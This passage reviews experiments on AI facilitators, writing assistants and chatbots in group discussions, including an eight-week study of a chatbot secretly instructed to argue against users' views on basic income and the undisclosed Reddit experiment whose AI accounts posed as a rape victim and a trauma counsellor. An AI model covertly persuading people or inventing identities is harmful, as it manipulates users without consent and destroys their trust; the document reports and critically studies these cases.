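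The researchers planned the analyses of consensus and preference in advance, but they describe those of allocations and conversation as exploratory because they had not worked out how many groups these would need. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 chances to find a shift. Both falls for the Global Fund for Women were also measured against the same unfacilitated chats, so if those groups happened to be unusually generous to it, both facilitators would seem to have steered money away.

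The researchers report p-values below 0.001, which would be convincing even after 18 comparisons. But each charity came up only once per group, so each comparison involves about 75 groups with a facilitator and 75 without. Members mostly agreed by the end, so the answers of three members provide little more information than one member's answer. If we assume that the groups' averages had a standard deviation of 15 points, a gap of 5.5 points would have a p-value of about 0.025. Among 18 comparisons, about one should fall below 0.05 by chance. The shift is a good reason to test for steering, but it does not establish that any took place.

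### When the group can be right or wrong

Nobody can say whether giving less to one good charity was an improvement. Researchers can judge a group's decision more easily in a hidden profile task, where each member has some facts that the others lack and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. Groups often fail these tasks because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

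In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave this kind of task to 138 groups of three, who had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. At the start, each member's facts favoured a different candidate. In a third of the groups, an AI facilitator wrote to the whole group, and in another third it wrote privately to each member. After each new message, a model rated whether a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or an argument for another candidate would help, and the facilitator sent a message only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. The facilitator was not told which candidate was best.

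Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) chose correctly; with either kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5 per cent). People's ratings of how well the discussion had gone and how hard they had worked were no different. In this experiment, the outcome changed without a change in how the discussion felt, roughly the reverse of the pattern Parisi and colleagues describe.

Part of the improvement may come from more agreement rather than better judgment. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, whoever they voted for. If half of the unfacilitated groups were unanimous, the reported odds ratios would imply that 80 to 83 per cent of the facilitated groups were too. Among unanimous groups, 65 per cent would then have been right without a facilitator and 68 to 70 per cent with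 one, so nearly all the gain would come from groups agreeing more often. If more than half of the unfacilitated groups were unanimous, better judgment would account for more of the gain.

Some direct evidence suggests that AI assistance improves the discussion process. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Groups whose members received private messages did not share significantly more of these facts, but they repeated common knowledge about half as often.

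In a larger experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 live groups chose a city for a sporting event. Groups had an AI facilitator, a human facilitator, a single message asking them to share information, or no help. The AI facilitator got the least active members to contribute more, and groups shared more information, but neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the final choice. The researchers think the groups still shared too little information to find the best city. The facilitator in the smaller experiment, which argued for alternatives, may have worked better because it also slowed down hasty agreement, but the two experiments also differed in task, model and group size.

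### Adding missing arguments

ArgumentBot, developed at the University of Zurich, contributes arguments that a group has overlooked. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments with the bot, involving 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from 66 experts' answers. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the chat with the list, and the bot posted a randomly chosen missing argument that began "Have you considered", without asking anyone to reply.

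The bot appeared either as an ordinary participant called Alex or as "Alex (Moderator)". The second experiment added versions labelled as AI. The table shows the average number of different arguments each group mentioned.

| Bot | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Participant labelled as AI | – | 16.4 |
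| Moderator labelled as AI | – | 16.6 |

The moderator version significantly increased the number of arguments per person in both experiments, with or without the AI label. The participant version did so only in the first. These are robust results from large samples, but the increase of one or two arguments per group is no bigger than the three arguments the bot itself posted. A reply to one of the bot's arguments counted as mentioning that argument, so the increase could mean that people answered the bot, not that it made them think of new points. Vuk and colleagues also did not make opinion change a main outcome.

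The AI label made no significant difference, which fits the earlier experiments in which openly labelled agents still influenced people. The label may still have weakened the moderator's effect, since the labelled moderator raised the number of arguments per person by 0.15 standard deviations and the unlabelled one by 0.23. That difference could be due to chance, but the true difference could also be larger.

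Vuk and colleagues also report that the bot did not make participation more balanced, but their measure, as they describe it, could not have detected such a change. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average and compared these ratios across conditions. The ratios in a group always average 1, however unequal the group is, so the reported effects had to be close to zero. For example, if four members write 10 comments each, every ratio is 1. If one writes 37 and the others write 1 each, the ratios are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which also average 1. The charity study used variance, which does not have this problem.

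Participants noticed new arguments but did not feel better represented. In the second experiment, people with the bot rated their opportunity to take part 0.12 to 0.20 standard deviations lower than people without it did. They also rated the discussion as less representative in three of the four versions. In a discussion of only ten minutes, a bot that raised a new subject every three minutes may have felt like an interruption.

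### Finding common ground

If persuasive arguments theory is right, giving a like-minded group arguments it hasn't considered should move it back towards the middle, whereas summarising what its members already agree on may make it more extreme.

Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, compared the two approaches with 16 master's students at Delft, split into four groups. Each group discussed two climate policies: making homeowners improve their buildings' energy performance, and expanding offshore wind power. The chat paused every two and a half minutes for a message from an AI agent. In one session, the agent used a survey of over 12,000 Dutch people to introduce a type of person whose view was missing, and raised objections from that perspective with supporting evidence. In the other, it summarised the common ground and suggested a compromise.

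Most groups became more moderate when the agent voiced missing perspectives. When it sought common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, most clearly one in which three of the four members opposed the policy at the start. The students also said that the missing perspectives made them reconsider more than the search for common ground did (average ratings of 5.17 and 3.98).

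The results go in the direction the theory predicts, but two groups out of four is also what a coin toss would give. The study included no discussions without AI, so we don't know how the groups would have moved on their own. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive. An agent that always argues for the missing side also pushes the discussion towards the middle, and whether that is desirable depends on the question.

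*Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper, describes Dynamic Deliberation, a method that aims both to find agreement and to deepen the discussion. Between rounds, an AI system drafts a consensus statement, as the Habermas Machine drafts one from written opinions. Participants vote on the statement, and the system proposes a narrower question for the next round that builds on the emerging agreement. The conversations became more nuanced, and participants preferred both the discussions and their outcomes. The effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views.

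This is encouraging, since people with extreme views are often the hardest to satisfy with a compromise. But a system that picks the next question also sets the agenda. If a group divides over whether to admit more refugees but agrees that applications take too long, a question about waiting times will produce more agreement without addressing the original dispute. Members may prefer that conversation for good reason, or because it avoids an argument.

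### Help with wording

An AI assistant can also influence a discussion without posting under its own name, by suggesting what people might write. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, tested this with 557 people in 60 sessions of 6 to 15 people. Small groups discussed a controversial political topic for three minutes, and members could then stay, join another group or start a new one. Each session had four of these rounds.

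In a third of the sessions, nobody had AI help. In another third, GPT-4o suggested messages that stated the participant's own view firmly, even if it was divisive. In the rest, its suggestions also drew on the other members' views and were aimed at finding common ground. Participants could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

The main measure was assortativity, the correlation between the opinions of people who share a group. Suppose two people are at +2 on an issue and two are at −2. Assortativity is 1 if they pair up with those who agree and −1 if each pairs up with an opponent. When the AI took the others' views into account in its suggestions, assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, significantly more than without AI, which means the groups became more mixed.

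The evidence that suggestions based only on a person's own view drive people apart is weaker. An early summary of the experiment described more clustering by opinion, but assortativity did not differ significantly from that in sessions without AI (p = 0.608). The average distance between groups' opinions did grow significantly faster than without AI. These results are compatible if most people gather in one large mixed group while a few with similar views form small ones, and Huq and colleagues report a pattern of this kind.

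These changes were in who people talked to, and only 6.4 per cent of participants changed their stated position during the session. Who people talk to could still affect their opinions later, given that like-minded groups in England ended up further apart than mixed ones.

Of all messages, 45 per cent came from the assistant when it supported the user's own view and 37 per cent when it considered other views. People sent 96 per cent of the suggestions they used unchanged. A member who reads a friendly concession therefore can't tell whether the sender has softened their view or only accepted a suggestion. The assistant could widen the gap between what people say and what they think, but the experiment did not measure that gap.

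In a 2026 supplement, which brought the total to 711 people, the researchers replaced the suggestions with written advice to acknowledge others' points, look for common ground and be cooperative. The advice made messages slightly more positive but did not make groups more mixed. This suggests that the AI had its effect by supplying the wording, although the researchers ran these sessions later and did not randomly assign people between them and the earlier ones.

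People who use a writing tool and people who read the results may judge it differently. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), Møller, Romero and colleagues put 680 Americans into groups of five, who discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI. The others had one of four tools:

- a chatbot to consult while writing
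- openings for a new comment
- feedback on drafts
- ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or were neutral

All four tools made comments longer, and the chatbot raised the average from 19 to 29 words. Suggested openings also spread participation more evenly. Writers with the chatbot or the ready-made replies became more likely to say that AI would encourage them to join online discussions. But no tool improved readers' opinion of the discussion, and all of them led to more dislikes. Readers found comments less informative in groups with the chatbot or the openings. They also believed that about 40 per cent of the others had used AI, compared with 14 per cent in groups where nobody had a tool.

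The ready-made replies could make a group look more united than it is. Participants chose an agreeing reply 49 per cent of the time and a disagreeing one 21 per cent, and they agreed slightly more often on basic income. Møller and colleagues interpret this as avoidance of conflict on divisive topics. People may also just agree most of the time anyway, since the experiment didn't measure how often the same people would have agreed in their own words.

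### What happens between the human members

An assistant that answers people promptly may lead them to reply to each other less. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 63 per cent of people who posted in all-human discussions received no reply. The share fell to 27 per cent with generic AI participants and 21 per cent with AI participants that had distinct personas. People replied to one another 0.35 times per participant when the agents were generic, compared with 0.48 in the all-human discussions. With the persona agents the figure was 0.50, so AI participants do not necessarily reduce conversation between people. These discussions were slower than a live chat, where a person would usually get an answer sooner.

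Nia Nixon and colleagues studied the same problem in live teamwork in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026). They used surveys and an analysis of the conversations to examine how people communicate with each other in sixteen teams, each made up of two undergraduates and an agent running on Gemini 2.5. With so few teams, even a comparison with sixteen all-human teams would need a difference of about one standard deviation to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, far larger than most effects of AI assistance described so far. Each team also has only one human relationship to study, and adding an AI to two people is a bigger change than adding one to a group of six.

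Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024), in *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, gave 20 teams a voice assistant that offered either helpful or misleading information about a puzzle. The assistant changed what the teams discussed and how, and the teams adopted language it introduced.

People's ratings of an AI may be a poor indicator of how their team is doing. *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study, found that low ratings of an AI teammate's helpfulness could coincide with improving perceptions of collaboration.

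### Better process or unnoticed steering

The experiments do not support the idea that AI assistance only makes discussions feel better. More groups chose the right candidate with Córdova's facilitator, although people rated the discussion no higher. ArgumentBot broadened the discussion but left some people feeling less represented. Writing tools often pleased the writers more than the readers. AI-guided reflection before a discussion improved the quality of what people said but did not lead to larger changes of opinion. The charity study comes closest to showing that AI assistance changes only how a discussion feels, but its task left almost no room for agreement to differ.

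It is harder to tell whether AI assistance improves the discussion or steers it, partly because the same message can do both. A facilitator that argues against the leading candidate steers the group, but the group benefits if it was heading for the wrong choice. On a question of values, nobody can check whether the group was steered in the right direction. The evidence for unnoticed steering is still weak, because the charity result was exploratory and the studies of AI teammates were small. But most studies would have missed such steering, because they measured how much people agreed or how they felt, not which option won.

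To test whether AI assistance changes the outcome or only how the discussion feels, a trial could randomly choose which member's proposal the facilitator restates first. If repetition steers groups, their decisions should end up closer to that proposal, whatever its merits. To measure how much people like simply having a facilitator, some groups would get one that writes equally long messages but only about the time left and the rules.

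| Measure | If the process is better | If the facilitator steers |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on a task with a right answer | More groups choose correctly, even when counting only unanimous groups | More groups choose correctly only when the restated proposal is right |
| Decision on a question of values | Does not depend on whose proposal came first | Moves towards the proposal that came first |
| Each member's influence on the decision | Becomes more equal | Depends on whom the facilitator repeated |
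| Private choice after learning what the facilitator did | Stays the same | Moves back |

For the third measure, researchers would have to compare each member's private starting position with the final decision. Counting messages would not be enough, because someone may write often and persuade nobody. Researchers should also ask everyone, including people in groups without AI, the same questions about feeling heard straight after each discussion. For the last measure, some people would read an unrelated text instead, since some answers change just because people are asked again.

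If the share of money that groups give a charity has a standard deviation of 15 points, as assumed earlier, a study would need about 117 groups in each of two conditions, or roughly 700 people in groups of three, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 5.5 points. The researchers would have to name the charity in advance. Parisi and colleagues recruited more than 700 people but spread them over nine charities and three kinds of chat.

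## Do the effects last, and do they hold outside experiments?

Most of the trials with AI facilitators and writing tools measured what people said or chose on the day of the experiment. The participants were usually strangers paid to discuss a set topic for a few minutes, who then went their separate ways. A discussion in a work chat or a family group differs in nearly all these respects. Some of these differences lead experiments to overestimate how much discussion changes people, while others lead them to miss changes.

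### What a short session leaves out

Paying participants probably inflates the effect of arguments, because people read messages they would skim in a family chat. Some may also give the answers they think the researchers want. Assigning topics also inflates the average effect, because everyone in the experiment hears the arguments, including the many people who would not discuss immigration or basic income in an ordinary week.

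Experiments with strangers tend to underestimate the pressure to agree, because strangers have little to lose by disagreeing. But a persuasive newcomer or AI agent may have more influence in these experiments than in an established team, because strangers, unlike colleagues, don't know whose confident claims usually turn out to be wrong.

Ratings taken minutes after a discussion can overstate lasting change because the arguments are still fresh. But ten minutes is too short for some kinds of influence to develop. People who defend a view every week may come to believe it more strongly, and group members may need several meetings to learn which opinions are unwelcome.

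Participants in online experiments can usually leave a discussion, but they may lose their payment if they do. This keeps people in conversations they would otherwise quit, which inflates the influence of an unpleasant or one-sided group on those who disagree with it. It also hides how a group can become more extreme when dissenters leave, even if nobody changes their mind. If four people rate a policy 2, 6, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale, their average is 5.25. If the person who gave the 2 leaves, the average rises to 6.33.

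Most of these expectations are untested in live groups. Researchers accept the distortions for the sake of control. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that controlled studies are precise but unrealistic, while experiments on live platforms capture real behaviour but can raise ethical and legal problems.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

An experiment from November 2026 shows how much it matters who chooses the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of two versions for the next eight weeks. The version given to 1,422 people had secret instructions to argue against their view on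 universal basic income. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, money or taxes. The other 1,738 people used an ordinary version. The researchers assigned 632 of these to a single conversation, as part of the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on basic income, and 514 of them took that survey.

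The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points in the intended direction, while quiet persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

One reason for the difference is that most people rarely discussed relevant subjects with the chatbot. Everyday money and work came up in 4.5 per cent of conversations, immigration in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly instructed chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home page. Even so, 40 per cent never saw a mention, and the chatbot raised the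 subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. In the open conversation, by contrast, everyone encountered the subject.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who met an argument for the chatbot's assigned side by 51 percentage points. If they affected only those people, the average effect on them was about

0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067,

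or 0.068 before rounding. This is twice the overall effect, but still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

| Estimate | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to quiet persuasion | 0.034 |
| People who met an argument because of it | 0.068 |
| The same, among people whose conversations offered an opening within a day of the final survey | 0.14 |
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |

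The third estimate suggests that timing also matters. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight after it, but by then some of the quiet mentions were weeks old. Who had a recent opening depended on how people used the chatbot, so this comparison is not randomised, but the result is what we would expect if the effects fade. The rest of the gap may come from how little the chatbot said. Its remarks on basic income had a median length of 54 words in the conversations that included them, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

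A pilot on the same platform gives better evidence of fading. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media was good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. If the effect of the open conversation on basic income faded in the same proportion, about 0.06 would remain after nine weeks, less than twice the effect of quiet persuasion. The effect of quiet persuasion was so small that Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks after the first, so nobody knows whether the effect of the open conversation faded this way.

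The experiment favoured quiet persuasion in some ways compared with everyday use. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and the researchers chose an issue on which many Americans have no firm opinion. But the researchers also kept the chatbot's instructions restrained to avoid making people suspicious, and a company could push harder. The company might lose users by doing so, since even these brief remarks made people slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to recommend it.

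### From one chatbot to a group

Someone alone with a chatbot decides what to talk about, but members of a group also read whatever the others bring up. Suppose six people in a group chat each raised money or work in 4.5 per cent of conversations, independently of one another. At least one of them would do so in

1 − (1 − 0.045)⁶ = 0.24,

or 24 per cent of conversations, and all six would see an AI agent's reply. An agent that takes part as a member could also change the subject itself, which would seem odd from an assistant helping someone plan a trip.

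An agent in a group could be more persuasive if others appear to agree with it. Once it has convinced one member, the others may hear the same argument from someone they know, and several agents can support each other. But group members can also contradict the agent, and they may object for different reasons, whereas the chatbot in the open conversation had to answer only one person's objections. The figure of 0.034 is therefore probably too low for an agent that argues in a live group, while 0.36 could be too high or too low.

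Measuring such small effects in groups would take a very large study. The estimate for quiet persuasion came from 2,566 people who completed the final survey. With groups of six and a within-group correlation of 0.2 (an illustrative figure), the same precision would require twice as many people (a design effect of 2), or about 5,100 in 855 groups.

Few researchers have checked whether the effects found in group studies last. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the America in One Room participants again after ten months, and Carlson and Settle repeated their questions three days after a face-to-face session. Hüning and colleagues asked chat participants how they had voted. But Li, Parisi, Song, Lee and Lee, and their colleagues all collected final ratings in the same session as the chat.

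Studies of single conversations with a chatbot differ on whether the effects last. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), one conversation produced changes that did not last until the follow-up, more than two weeks later. The changes may have been genuine but brief, or people may have been responding to the situation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports more durable effects from conversations of about five minutes, in which a chatbot tried to change people's judgments of how immoral an act was.

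A follow-up with strangers could also underestimate how long an effect lasts in a permanent group. Strangers return to friends and relatives who never heard the discussion, whereas colleagues who reach agreement keep meeting people who share their view. To test this, researchers would have to recruit existing teams, randomly assign whole teams to discussions, and survey members privately for several months.

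### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change the views of people who did not know they were in an experiment, to avoid the artificiality of paid sessions. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their view. According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), 9 to 18 per cent of the AI comments earned a delta, depending on how the models wrote them, compared with 3 per cent of human comments. The highest rate came from comments tailored to personal details, such as age and political leaning, that another model had inferred from the person's posts.

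The comparison with humans is weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment, but not to AI or human comments. They chose posts that the models could answer without recent knowledge, and a model picked the best of 16 drafts for each post. People choose what to answer for their own reasons and may write only a sentence. The analysis also covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers excluded posts that had since been deleted.

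A delta also measures only what someone says in public, in a community that encourages people to admit when they have changed their mind. The summary reports no private ratings or follow-up. The comments typically appeared about 15 minutes after the original post, so the discussions were not live.

Some of the persuasion may have come from invented experience rather than better arguments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed moderators to release them. They found that the accounts claimed an identity in 43 per cent of these comments and appealed to personal experience in 65 per cent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others.

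The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. They admitted breaking the community's rule against AI comments, but said disclosure would have made the study impossible and the topic was important enough to justify it. Critics replied that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and damaged their trust in the community. The lead researcher received a formal warning. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the university said the results would not be published, and Reddit considered legal action. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university's ethics committee planned stricter reviews and coordination with online communities.

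The dispute makes similar field tests harder to justify, because their realism depends on people not knowing what they have joined. The problem is greater in a group, where one member's consent does not cover the others who read the agent's messages. Velez and colleagues compromised in private chats by telling participants that they might see persuasive information, but not what it would be about. A group version would need that consent from every member, and people might then watch for an agent.

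Other designs protect bystanders but lose some of the interaction. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a tool that shows participants researcher-written posts inside the real Reddit interface and stops their replies from reaching the community. Participants still wrongly believe others can see their comments, and no other user can answer them. Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose experiments on open platforms such as Bluesky, where outside researchers can change components such as the ranking of posts. This approach is better suited to studying what people see than to studying hidden members of a small group.

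### Why AI agents cannot stand in for people

Simulating the whole group with AI agents would avoid deceiving anyone and cost far less, but simulated groups tend to agree too readily. In a comparison of 20 groups, *DEBATE* found that disagreement between members' private opinions fell by 0.33 among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B and by only 0.11 among people. The result also depended on the agents' setup. When the researchers removed each agent's first opinion and first message from its memory, the fall among agents running on GPT-4o mini grew from 0.32 to 0.59.

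*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) examined how strongly agents hold on to their first opinion. It used a version of the averaging model in which

next opinion = s × (weighted average of the group's opinions) + (1 − s) × (own first opinion),

where s is the person's susceptibility to the group. Someone who starts at 2 in a group with an average of 6 moves to 3.2 if s is 0.3, but to 5.2 if it is 0.8. The agents' average susceptibility was above 0.8 for every type of model tested. Agents like these could make a group of stubborn people look easy to reconcile.

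Language models' training data also includes descriptions of the classic experiments that researchers might use to check them. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested whether this matters by repeating five experiments with and without naming them in the prompt. The table shows how often the models followed a unanimous wrong majority in a text version of Asch's line task.

| Model | Described as a routine task | Described as Asch's experiment | Described as Asch's experiment, with instructions to be agreeable |
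|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83% | 97% |

Asch's students conformed on 36.8 per cent of trials in which the rest of the group gave a wrong answer about the length of lines. The agreeable Llama 3.3 70B came close to that figure, at 46 per cent, but its conformity fell to 4 per cent when Bose replaced the lines with strings of unfamiliar symbols. This suggests that it was partly repeating what it had learned about the original experiment. A simulation that reproduces a famous result may therefore be useless for predicting what people would do in a new situation.

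People often continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but gpt-oss-120B also showed almost no such tendency under any instructions. Bose tested four of the five effects only on this model. The results show that models can differ sharply from people, but the planned experiments on bystanders and group polarisation have not yet been run, so the results do not show how a simulated group discussion would turn out. Conformity also depends on the task, since the models Soffer and colleagues tested sometimes followed a wrong majority without any mention of Asch.

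Running more copies of a model does not create a more varied population. If the copies' answers had a correlation of 0.9, for example, 1,000 copies would provide about as much information as one independent participant (a design effect of about 900). Giving the copies different personas may add variety, but researchers would still need data from real people to know whether it matched the variety among humans.

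These objections do not apply to experiments in which agents talk to real people, because the agents are part of what the researchers are testing and don't have to behave like humans. The people's reactions are also genuine. Simulations such as those by De Marzo and colleagues are a sound way to study how agents influence one another, but neither all-agent nor all-human groups can show what happens when the two mix. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, mixed groups did not change steadily in one direction as the share of agents grew. If that pattern holds up in more groups, researchers could not have predicted it by interpolating between the results of all-human and all-agent groups.
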